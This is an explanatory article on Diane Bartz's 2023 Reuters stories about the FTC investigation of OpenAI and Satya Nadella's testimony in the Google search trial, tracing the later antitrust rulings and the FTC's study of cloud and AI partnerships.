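# Diane Bartz's Reuters reporting on antitrust scrutiny of AI firms and partnerships

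## Who is Diane Bartz, and which AI stories did she write?

Diane Bartz is a journalist who covered US antitrust enforcement for the news agency Reuters from 2007 until about the end of 2023. Antitrust is the American name for competition law, the rules against cartels, abusive monopolies and harmful mergers. In her last year there, US competition officials made their first moves on generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. She certainly wrote two Reuters stories on AI that year, one of them with four colleagues. The first reported a federal investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The second covered testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in the government's monopoly case against Google.

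Most public information about Bartz's career comes from a short notice in Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists' job changes. She worked at Agence France-Presse from 1991 to 1999, writing and editing English copy on US issues and translating stories about Latin America and Canada from Spanish and French. At various points in her career, she also covered the war in Bosnia, elections in Mexico, El Salvador and Nicaragua, and a hostage-taking by rebels in Peru. She moved to Reuters in 1999 and spent eight years as an editor before taking up antitrust. She had covered antitrust for fifteen years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

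Insurance Journal, a trade magazine, reprinted ten of her stories between June 2022 and January 2023, which give a fair idea of what she covered just before AI became part of her beat. Six concern Google or Meta, the parent of Facebook. In one, the Justice Department accuses Google of abusing its dominance in digital advertising; in another, Google asks a court to throw out a separate government suit; in a third, Meta fights the Federal Trade Commission over the future of virtual reality. The other four deal with the planned $25 billion merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, a proposed ban on contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor, the antitrust agencies' budget, and the middlemen in the US drug trade. None of the ten is about AI. Most are about filings, hearings and agency votes, and her two confirmed AI stories are similar, with one about an agency's demand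 for records and the other about a day of court proceedings.

### The agencies and the law

Two federal bodies enforce US antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The FTC has up to five commissioners, and Lina Khan chaired it throughout 2023. Jonathan Kanter led the Antitrust Division from 2021 to 2024. Either body can investigate a company, challenge a merger or sue over a monopoly, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Unlike the Antitrust Division, the FTC also handles consumer protection.

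The Sherman Act of 1890 is the oldest of the statutes. Its first section forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing or bid rigging, and prosecutors can treat the worst of these as crimes. How the law treats an agreement depends a good deal on the relationship between the parties. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2024), a law firm's review of the agencies' work, describes an appeals court decision of December 2023 that reversed a bid-rigging conviction. A manufacturer and a distributor had submitted bids for the same contracts. The court held that, because of this vertical relationship, the indictment did not state a "per se" offence, meaning one so plainly harmful that prosecutors need not prove its effect on the market.

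Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by shutting rivals out. Having a monopoly is legal if it comes from a better product, more business skill or better luck. So a court has to decide whether the company has monopoly power in a properly defined market, and then how it got or kept that power. In the case in which Nadella testified, the government said that Google, with some 90% of the search market, was illegally paying $10 billion a year to phone makers and wireless carriers to be the default search engine on their devices, according to Bartz's story as reprinted by TechCentral, a South African technology site. Google answered that it led the market because its search engine was better.

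Mergers come under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which bars an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Because of the word "may", the agencies can act on a forecast, before any harm has happened. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 gives them time to do so by requiring the parties to larger deals to notify both agencies in advance and then wait. The FTC revises the size thresholds every year; Greenberg Traurig (2024), another law firm, dates the approval of that year's figures to January 22. The FTC sued to stop the Kroger deal in February 2024, after Bartz's departure notice had appeared, and a federal judge blocked it that December.

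News stories tend to use "probe" for several things. The differences matter for AI because most of the government's early activity stopped well short of an accusation.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency conduct studies by ordering companies to supply information, without accusing them of breaking the law. A 6(b) inquiry usually ends in a report, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. In January 2024, the FTC used this power to examine AI partnerships, deals in which a large cloud company invests in an AI developer and usually also supplies the developer's computing power or sells its models. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to Greenberg Traurig.

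A civil investigative demand is a more targeted tool, a compulsory request for documents and answers, much like a subpoena, that an agency issues when it is investigating a possible violation. The FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand of this type in July 2023. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce it. Receiving one is unpleasant and expensive, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing, and agencies close many investigations without bringing a case.

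The government does not commit itself to an accusation it must prove until it files a lawsuit. The Justice Department has to bring its antitrust cases in federal court. The FTC can do the same, or it can file a complaint before its own administrative judge.

The OpenAI investigation in the July 2023 story was a consumer-protection matter, not an antitrust one. The FTC was using its powers over unfair or deceptive practices to examine possible harm to people's reputations and the security of their data. Bartz was an antitrust reporter, but she presumably had the story because her beat included the FTC, which handles both kinds of work.

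The FTC and the Justice Department have overlapping powers, so they use a process called clearance to decide which of them investigates a given company. Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, explained the practice to Jody Godoy for *US sets stage for antitrust probes into Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia*, a June 2024 Reuters story. Baer said each agency normally takes the lead where it has built up expertise, but the heads of the two agencies occasionally meet to divide the work. They made such an agreement about the big technology companies in 2019. The FTC later sued Meta and Amazon, and the Justice Department sued Google and Apple.

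### How wire stories lose their authors

It is hard to list the AI stories that a news agency reporter wrote in a single year, because most readers never see the agency's own copy. Reuters sells its stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which can cut them, give them new headlines and adapt them to their house style. Wire reporters write with this in mind. They put the main news at the top and background at the bottom, so that an editor in a hurry can cut from the end and still have a story that makes sense.

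The byline, which names who wrote a story, often disappears when other outlets republish a news agency's work. This happened to an Associated Press report on Khan's April 2023 warning that the government would "not hesitate to crack down" on harmful uses of AI. *Fortune*'s version names the reporter, Matt O'Brien (2023), at the top. The version in Courthouse News, Associated Press' *US officials seek to crack down on harmful AI products*, begins with the same sentence about Khan's warning but credits the story only to "(AP)".

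TechCentral's reprint of Bartz's Nadella story credits "Agency Staff" under the headline and names her only in the last line, "Diane Bartz, (c) 2023 Reuters". The reprint also changes "check" to "cheque" in Nadella's Washington testimony about Google.

Even complete credits don't always show how much each person contributed. Godoy's June 2024 story, as carried by the Indian site ThePrint, has one name at the top, but the credits at the foot list Godoy in New York and Gnaneshwar Rajan in Bengaluru as reporters, along with three editors. The July 2023 OpenAI story has five names and no indication of who did what. Bartz is listed first, and her beat was the FTC, but any estimate of how much of the text she wrote would be a guess. The story credits *The Washington Post* with reporting the investigation first.

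A wire story also doesn't show what its reporter believes, because the form requires the reporter to attribute every contested statement to someone, such as a witness, an agency or an unnamed source. Nadella complained about Google's exclusive deals with publishers, and Bartz's report of his complaint is not evidence that she agreed.

### The stories and their bylines

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct, credits the story on the OpenAI investigation to Bartz, Dey and colleagues (2023). Its listing includes the Reuters headline, *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements*, alongside its own. TechCentral credits Bartz at the foot of its reprint of the Nadella story. Both credits are second-hand, but they seem safe to accept because a republisher has little reason to invent a reporter's name.

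Several other Reuters stories from 2023 are on or near her beat. *US FTC leaders will target AI that violates civil rights* reports remarks by Khan and two fellow commissioners that spring; the reprint in the Philippine newspaper *BusinessWorld* ends with just the word "Reuters". *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) covers a July hearing at which senators discussed AI and biological weapons. The copies in the Malaysian paper *The Star* and in ThePrint open with the agency's name and no reporter's. MalaysiaNow's copy of *Alarmed by AI's potential, US Senate to summon experts* (2023) lists Reuters as the author.

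Bartz was Reuters' antitrust reporter, but she shared the beat. Four of the ten stories in Insurance Journal's list name a second reporter: David Shepardson on two, and Katie Paul and Alexandra Alper on one each. Bartz, any of these colleagues, or someone else could have written the FTC story. The same is true of Reuters' coverage of Kanter's remarks on AI in spring 2023 and of an opinion piece on AI regulation that Khan published that May. Without bylines, all of these stories are best credited to "Reuters".

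| Date | Subject | Byline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | FTC commissioners on AI and existing law | Reuters | Agency's name at the foot of *BusinessWorld*'s reprint |
| 13 July 2023 | FTC investigation of OpenAI | Diane Bartz, Mrinmay Dey, Samrhitha Arunasalam, Aditya Soni, Yuvraj Malik | Author list at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| Late July 2023 | Senate hearing on AI and biological weapons | Reuters | Agency's name at the top in *The Star* and ThePrint |
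| Late July 2023 | Senate plans for further AI hearings | Reuters | Agency's name as author in MalaysiaNow |
| Early October 2023 | Nadella's testimony in the Google trial | Diane Bartz | Credit at the foot of TechCentral's reprint |
| January 2024 | FTC inquiry into AI partnerships | Reuters | No confirmed byline; later than Bartz's departure notice |
| June 2024 | Division of the Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia probes | Jody Godoy | Byline and reporting credit in ThePrint |

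### When she left Reuters

The last two rows depend partly on when Bartz left, and there is little evidence of the date. The Talking Biz News notice is undated and uses the words "is leaving", which don't establish her final day. The site numbers its pages roughly in order of publication, and her notice is number 167266. Page 167087, Chris Roush (2023), *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years*, is dated 21 December 2023. Page 167353, Roush (2024), *Hirschhorn named Quartz editor in chief*, is dated 2 January 2024. Her notice therefore probably appeared between those dates.

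That range is an inference, because the site's numbers do not strictly follow publication order. Later in January 2024, Roush's *Semafor hires McEnery to cover business and finance* came out on the 19th with the number 167747, while Roush's *Business Insider reporter Licea departs for freelancing* came out on the 17th with the higher number 167760. The range could easily be off by a few days in either direction, but an error of several weeks would be surprising.

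The FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships began in late January 2024, about three weeks after the latest date in that range. Bartz could conceivably still have been working out her notice, but there is no good reason to credit her with the story.

Jody Godoy, not Bartz, wrote Reuters' June 2024 story that the FTC and the Justice Department had divided the AI investigations between them. Ahmed (2020) reported in *Reuters Legal hires Godoy as legal reporter* that Godoy had joined Reuters' legal news service in September 2020 to cover securities and banking, after more than five years at the legal news site Law360. The stories in Insurance Journal's *Articles by Jody Godoy* show that Godoy's work later moved into Bartz's former beat. Their subjects include the FTC's decision to drop its case against Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the maker of "Call of Duty", and a Republican proposal to stop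 states from regulating AI for ten years.

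## What did her 2023 stories report about OpenAI, Google and AI?

On 13 July 2023, Bartz and four colleagues reported that the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law by putting people's reputations and data at risk. They called the investigation the strongest regulatory threat the company had faced. In its demand for records, the FTC asked what OpenAI had done about the risk that its products would make false or disparaging claims about real people.

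*US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements*, by Bartz and Dey, first ran without a reply from the company. A later version, reprinted in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management, added one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman tweeted that GPT-4, then the company's newest model, was built on years of safety research, and that OpenAI designs its systems to learn about the world, not about private individuals. "Of course we will work with the FTC," he added. Both versions place Bartz in Washington and the other reporters in Bengaluru, so she probably handled the FTC side.

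### What the FTC wanted to know

*The Washington Post*, which broke the news, published the demand the same day with parts blacked out. The law firm Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* reports that the FTC asked OpenAI 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents.

The FTC asked OpenAI where it got its training data, how it vetted the data, and how it kept personal information out. It also asked about a March 2023 incident that briefly exposed users' sensitive data. Other questions covered how OpenAI handled complaints that a model had made false statements about someone, how it tested for such statements, and whether it treated public figures differently.

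All of this falls under section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". None of the questions that Mintz lists depends on OpenAI's size or its treatment of rivals. An antitrust investigator would have asked who else sells chatbots and whether OpenAI's contracts kept those companies from reaching customers. A hurried reader of the Reuters story could miss the difference. Its first sentence refers to consumer protection laws, but it then presents the investigation as another of Khan's efforts to rein in technology companies, next to the FTC's recent court defeat in a merger case, over Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard.

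The FTC had pursued both kinds of harm before. Mintz cites a 2011 settlement with Facebook over privacy and a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than 600 people taking Prozac. The Lilly case is an imperfect precedent because Lilly allegedly revealed true information about its own customers, whereas the FTC was asking OpenAI about false statements, possibly about people who had never used ChatGPT. If the agency had sued, it would probably have had to explain why those people counted as injured consumers.

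These 2023 stories cover only the start of the investigation. Mintz thought it could lead to fines or a consent decree, a settlement that places continuing obligations on a company. FTC investigations are normally confidential, and the agency can close one without announcing it, so a lack of news would not show whether the FTC had dropped the matter or was still investigating. Italy, which the Reuters story also mentions, had acted faster and more openly. Its privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in March 2023, and the service returned after OpenAI agreed to add age checks and let Europeans keep their information out of training.

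### Nadella's argument

Nadella testified on 2 October 2023, in the fourth week of the Google trial. Bartz led her story with his remarks on AI. He said that building AI takes computing power and data, and that Microsoft could pay for the computing power: "No problem, we are happy to put in the dollars." He was more worried about data. Publishers were telling him that Google would pay for exclusive use of their content and that "you have to match it". He said this reminded him of "the early phases of distribution deals", referring to the default-search contracts at the centre of the case.

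The comparison depends on articles being harder to replace than servers. Microsoft can order another server if Google buys one, but if Google buys exclusive rights to a newspaper's archive, there is no second copy to license, so a rival has to outbid Google or do without.

TechCentral's reprint of Bartz's story omits where Google's money would come from, but GeekWire, a technology news site that drew on reports by The Verge and Bloomberg, reported that Nadella feared Google would pay for the deals with its search profits. He described a "vicious cycle" in which exclusive content would improve Google's AI, the better AI would attract more users, and those users would bring in more profit.

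The Information, another technology site, reported that, according to Nadella, Google would also offer websites higher placement in its search results in return for exclusive data. This is arguably more worrying for competition than paying for the data, because Microsoft could match a payment but had no comparable search traffic to offer.

Nadella was describing what publishers had told him, and in these accounts he did not produce a signed contract. Publishers in a negotiation have a reason to mention a rich rival bidder. Nadella suspected Apple of something similar, testifying that he believed it had used its talks with Microsoft to "bid up the price" of its deal with Google, according to a Bloomberg report cited by GeekWire.

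Microsoft also stood to gain from the case. Bartz mentions near the end of her story that it had invested heavily in OpenAI and competed with Google's Bard chatbot. The Information said more bluntly that Nadella had every reason to give the judge the most extreme picture. The government wanted a ruling that would in effect void Google's deal with Apple, and Microsoft could then have bid to replace Google. Nadella had boasted that Bing would "make Google dance" eight months earlier, when Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to the search engine.

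### Google's answer

John Schmidtlein, Google's lead lawyer, argued that Bing had lost on its merits. Microsoft had won default status on some Verizon phones in 2008 and on BlackBerry and Nokia phones in 2011, but users still went to Google. Schmidtlein blamed Microsoft's own mistakes, such as spending too little on servers and engineers and failing to see the importance of mobile phones. Nadella conceded that Bing had less than 20% of searches on laptops, even though most laptops run Microsoft's software and have Bing as the default.

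Judge Amit Mehta then asked Nadella why Apple would switch to Bing, given its lower quality. Bartz wrote that the question suggested Google's argument had interested the judge. She offered little other interpretation of the day's events. Her reading of the question was fair, though it was a poor predictor of the eventual ruling.

Google's answers in her story all concern search, and she reports no reply to the point about publishers. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, for Bloomberg, that Google's executives did discuss AI later that month. The Justice Department argued that Google had held back generative AI to protect its search monopoly, then rushed it out under an internal "code red" once Microsoft moved. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, said the company had waited because of concerns about accuracy and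 toxic content. Google also argued that a search engine now needed less data from its users, because language models learn from existing text. If so, the advantage Google gained from its huge number of searches would matter less.

### What another reporter chose

The Associated Press's report on the same testimony, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023), focused instead on default settings and how little AI had done for Bing. Google had been arguing that chatbots such as ChatGPT made search more competitive. Nadella denied that AI had led to dramatic shifts in Bing's market share and said downloads of the revamped app were nothing to "write home about". Naishadham does not mention the publisher deals.

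The two accounts are compatible. Nadella was saying that AI had not yet helped Microsoft in search and might soon help Google. Naishadham reported mostly the first point and Bartz mostly the second, so Bartz's story is more useful for tracing how the case came to cover AI. It is unclear whether Bartz left out Nadella's description of Google's claim that users can easily change their defaults as "bogus". GeekWire credits the quote to a Reuters report, but the word does not appear in TechCentral's reprint, so either Reuters ran more than one version or TechCentral cut the line.

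### The ruling on search

On 5 August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive agreements with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. Bartz's story had given the government's figure of $10 billion a year for payments under such agreements. Mehta put Google's payments to its distribution partners at more than $26 billion in 2021, though the two totals may not cover the same payments.

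Mehta (2025) accepts part of Google's argument about quality in *United States v. Google LLC*, the later opinion on remedies. He repeats his finding that Google has the best search engine in the industry and accepts that Microsoft's failure in mobile helped Google. But a search engine's quality depends partly on how many people use it. Each search adds data on what people look for and which results they find useful, and Google uses that data at every stage, from finding pages to ranking them. The contracts covered the access points for about half of all US searches. In a sample of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched on Google or Bing over a week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing's lower quality was therefore partly a result of Google's market position, which the contracts had helped to maintain.

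Mehta also found a cycle much like the one Nadella feared. Without serious rivals, Google could raise search advertising prices, and it used the extra profit to pay for the next round of exclusive deals. In those deals, Google was paying for default placement, not for articles to train AI.

Generative AI played a small part in the 2024 decision. Contrary to Google's argument about language models, Mehta found that it had not, "or at least, not yet", removed or much reduced the need for user data in search. No witness at the first trial testified that AI products posed a near-term threat to search engines.

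### How the remedies came to cover AI

AI had become central to the case by the remedies hearing in 2025. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. The government now wanted an order to keep Google from extending its dominance of search into AI.

Google objected that AI products were outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta disagreed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September. He reasoned that chatbots could threaten Google's monopoly because, although they work differently from search engines, both answer a broad range of questions. He also had a precedent from the government's old case against Microsoft, in which a court had extended its order to server technology that was not the focus of the original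 violation.

Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant or Gemini chatbot app. A phone maker that takes Google's money can therefore also install ChatGPT. This bears directly on Nadella's comparison with distribution deals, since Google can't distribute its chatbot through the kind of exclusive contract it used for search.

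The order does much less about the profits. Mehta agreed that Google's extra revenue came from its illegal conduct, but he let it keep paying for placement. He reasoned that a ban could have hurt phone makers and small browser developers, and that many distributors would have kept Google as the default anyway, leaving it with the same traffic and billions of dollars more to spend. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome.

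Google does have to share some data with qualified competitors. They can get parts of its search index and of its records of how users interact with results, and can use its search results while they build their own technology. Mehta changed the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. The data can help a rival find and rank web pages, but it doesn't solve the shortage Nadella described, because it doesn't give the rival the right to train a model on a publisher's work.

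The parties then argued for three months over the wording. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025, issued with the final judgment, defines a generative AI product. The government's definition would have covered any software that uses the technology, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Mehta limited it to products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function. Competitors must also requalify every year, so that a company can't obtain Google's data and then abandon its plans to compete. The judgment lasts six years, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

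### The publisher deals

The government asked Mehta to bar Google from signing exclusive content agreements and from requiring that publishers give no rival better terms. Mehta refused because he saw no evidence that Google had made an exclusive agreement with any publisher.

The government relied on Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive, who testified that Google could pay much more than others and secure terms at least as good as any rival's, but he did not identify an exclusive deal. Google's economic expert, Lorin Hitt, testified that publishers had not gravitated towards exclusive deals and that "everybody's working with everybody else". Google named several publishers that had agreements with both Google and a competitor. Mehta's discussion of the issue does not mention Nadella's testimony. That testimony might not have helped the government much, because Nadella had described what publishers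 said Google was offering, and by then the question was what Google had signed.

The government also wanted publishers to have more control over how Google uses their pages. Publishers can already keep their content out of the training of Google's main models. But to keep it out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, they have to stop Google from crawling their sites, which may remove them from search altogether. Mehta acknowledged the problem, but he had heard from no publisher at the hearing and thought the issue was too far removed from the illegal contracts. So the judgment largely doesn't address Google's power over publishers, which The Information had brought up in its account of Nadella's testimony. Even without an exclusive contract, a publisher that depends on Google for readers may let Google use its work.

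Mehta called the AI field highly competitive, and the evidence at the hearing did not suggest that Google had taken it over. OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini. But AI had helped Google in search. Its US searches rose 1.5% to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, government lawyers asked the federal appeals court in Washington to uphold the finding against Google but reverse the decision that lets it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case have made a similar request. They argue that without a ban on payments for default placement, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as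 quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This resembles Nadella's complaint about search profits, which concerned publishers' content rather than defaults.

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," its lawyers write, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in the trial court, Google accuses the government of demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

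## Why did Khan and Kanter fear concentration in AI, and what did the FTC's inquiry find?

Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter began warning about AI before Nadella testified in the Google trial. They feared that a few large companies controlled what every AI developer needs, such as chips, data centres and data, and could use that control to choose which developers succeeded. In January 2024, the FTC opened a study of the largest deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff found terms that could tie developers to their backers, but did not try to establish whether the deals had harmed competition or broken the law.

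### How the argument developed

At the South by Southwest festival in March 2023, Kanter described AI as a set of tools and said the Antitrust Division had hired data scientists to understand it. The division called this work "Project Gretzky", after the ice hockey player's line about anticipating where the puck will go, according to Competition Policy International, a competition-law news site. On 27 March, Khan and Kanter both said they were watching competition in AI, as Perlman (2023) reported in *FTC, DOJ Both Eyeing AI Competition Issues*. Khan's reason was that machine learning needs huge amounts of data and storage, and she said the FTC had to make sure it was not "just another site for big companies to become bigger", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Reviewing Competition, Deception in Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

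Khan explained the reasoning in a *New York Times* opinion piece on 3 May. "A handful of powerful businesses control the necessary raw materials," she wrote, meaning cloud services, computing power and large stores of data. She argued that these businesses could use them to "exclude or discriminate against downstream rivals". FTC staff later quoted that line in their report on the inquiry, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

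A start-up that competes with Google's chatbot, for example, might rent computing power from Google's cloud business. Google could charge the start-up more, make it wait longer for chips, or give another developer a better deal. But this would lose Google cloud revenue, and the start-up could go to Amazon or Microsoft instead. The tactic is likely to be profitable only if the other suppliers are full or also have reasons to turn the start-up away. So Khan's argument depends heavily on how scarce computing power is.

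*Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023), published in *Fortune*, describes how Khan also drew on history. She treated the rise of today's internet giants two decades earlier as a warning, and the cases against IBM and AT&T as models. IBM began selling its software separately from its computers under pressure from a 1969 antitrust suit, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in a 1982 settlement. But both companies were already dominant when the government sued (IBM had 70% of the computer market), and the cases lasted 13 and 8 years. The cases are better evidence that antitrust action can help new companies than that officials can tell early on which markets need it.

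At an FTC conference on AI on 25 January 2024, Khan spoke about "bottlenecks across the AI stack". The stack is the chain of products behind an AI application, from chips through cloud computing to models. According to the FTC's extracts from the speech, she said that companies that controlled cloud computing or GPUs, the chips used to train most large models, might impose coercive terms or charge "extractive fees". She also argued that training models gives companies another reason to collect personal data, and that they may break privacy law to build market power.

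### Kanter's concern about creators

Kanter shared most of this analysis. At a Stanford workshop on 30 May 2024, he said that companies that were already dominant could benefit from AI's need for data and computing power, and from network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. But in his prepared text, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, he gave more space to writers, artists and journalists. He feared that AI companies would gain monopsony power over them, which is a dominant buyer's power to underpay sellers who have no one else to sell to. He asked what incentive anyone would have to produce more work if AI companies took people's work without paying for it.

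Nadella had told the court almost the reverse, that Google might pay publishers more than its rivals could match. The two concerns are compatible, because a company that outbids everyone today may later be the only buyer. But a bidding war is good for publishers in the short run, and an agency that stopped one might leave them with less money.

Kanter also said more than Khan about timing. In a *Financial Times* interview that June, he said regulators worried that AI was "at the high-water mark of competition, not the floor", as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Antitrust Chief to Prioritize AI Sector Amid Monopoly Concerns* (2024). In other words, competition might only decline from there. He argued that officials who step in early "can be less invasive", presumably because changing a contract is easier than breaking up a company. The Google search case somewhat supports his argument, since the government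 sued in 2020 and Mehta did not order remedies until 2025. But officials who act early also have less evidence that a market needs their help.

On 23 July 2024, Khan and Kanter issued a statement with their counterparts in Britain and the European Union. *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) listed three risks: a few companies could control key inputs, large technology companies could extend their existing power into AI, and partnerships could make both problems worse. It also included Kanter's point about creators and called for fair dealing, products that work together, and choice. The officials acknowledged that some partnerships "may not harm competition", and the statement did not commit any of the four agencies to a case.

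### The FTC's orders

The FTC announced its 6(b) inquiry on the day of Khan's speech. It sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commissioners voted 3–0, but all three were Democrats because both Republican seats were vacant.

*FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns* (Nylen, 2024) put the investments at more than $19 billion. Microsoft accounted for more than $13 billion, Amazon for up to $4 billion and Google for $2 billion. None of the companies had to notify the agencies in advance, although large mergers require such notice. Microsoft's stake did not give it control of OpenAI under US law, and OpenAI was a nonprofit. Amazon and Google had used convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares and require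 no notice until they do. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter accused the technology companies of designing the deals to avoid the notification rules and warned that studying a market was no substitute for enforcing the law.

The FTC asked for the contracts and the reasons behind them. It also asked how much influence each investor had over its partner's products, prices and staff, and whether the investor had a board seat. It requested senior managers' analyses of how the deals would affect competition, and anything the companies had given to other governments. Finally, it sought documents going back to January 2022 on exclusivity and on each company's willingness to supply computing power or AI products to others. This request bore most directly on Khan's argument, because any plan by a cloud company to disadvantage its partner's rivals would probably appear in those documents.

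Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment to Nylen. The South China Morning Post's *US opens antitrust probe on investments by Microsoft in OpenAI* includes replies that Reuters got from two of the companies. Microsoft said collaboration between American companies had put the United States ahead in AI. Google said the inquiry might shed light on companies that lock in their customers, which was probably a criticism of Microsoft. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Reuters that the agency was signalling "we're watching, we're learning and we will continue to observe". He thought it was preparing for possible action later, which fairly describes what the orders could achieve.

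### The terms of the deals

FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. By then the companies had expanded the partnerships. The staff compiled these figures from public sources:

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
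| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore goes back to the investor, which the staff called "circular spending". This arrangement lowers the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The developer gets computing power at a discount, sometimes much larger than those the cloud company advertises to other customers, though the staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated privately.

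In return for their money, the cloud companies received equity or rights to profits, plus a share of some of the developers' revenue. OpenAI had reportedly capped Microsoft's share of its profits at $92 billion. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. In internal documents, some companies discussed the possibility that the cloud company would eventually buy its partner.

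The investors' influence varied. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024 and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, so it couldn't use early access to win customers.

The staff's most useful findings concern information passing between the partners, because these were the least public beforehand. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI developers would need from data centres. Some engineers worked inside the partner company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. All three cloud companies were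 building models that could compete with those of the companies they had funded.

The FTC had to protect trade secrets, so it blacked out many names and details. The staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership included a term, but didn't say which partnership. Readers can't tell whether the most restrictive terms came from a single deal or were spread across all three, which makes it much harder to judge how much power any one investor had.

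### The risks the staff identified

The staff thought the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power. In 2023, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips. These documents show a shortage and suggest that large deals made it worse, but they don't show that a cloud company refused a startup to protect its partner. The staff did not know whether the shortage had since eased.

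Leaving a partner could also be difficult. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon's and Google's AI chips are available only through their own clouds. A developer that builds its models around Amazon's chips would have to rewrite some of its software and move its data to leave. The staff worried that spending promises and exclusivity clauses would add to these technical difficulties.

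They were also concerned that the partnerships could concentrate scarce engineering talent in a few companies, and that cloud companies could use what they learned from their partners to compete with them. One respondent's document mentioned the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research, but the staff did not report an instance of this.

The FTC staff acknowledged that they could conclude little. They had documents from five companies and no evidence from other developers, cloud companies or customers. They did not define a market or measure prices, and they wrote that the partnerships' effect on competition was "beyond the scope" of the report. They also did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. Khan was firmer in the FTC's press release, saying the report shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff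 had mostly written that the partnerships "could" or "might" have these effects.

### Ferguson's dissent

All five commissioners, by then including two Republicans, voted to release the report. One of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, became FTC chair three days later. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the deal terms but objected to the section on possible harms. He advised readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves.

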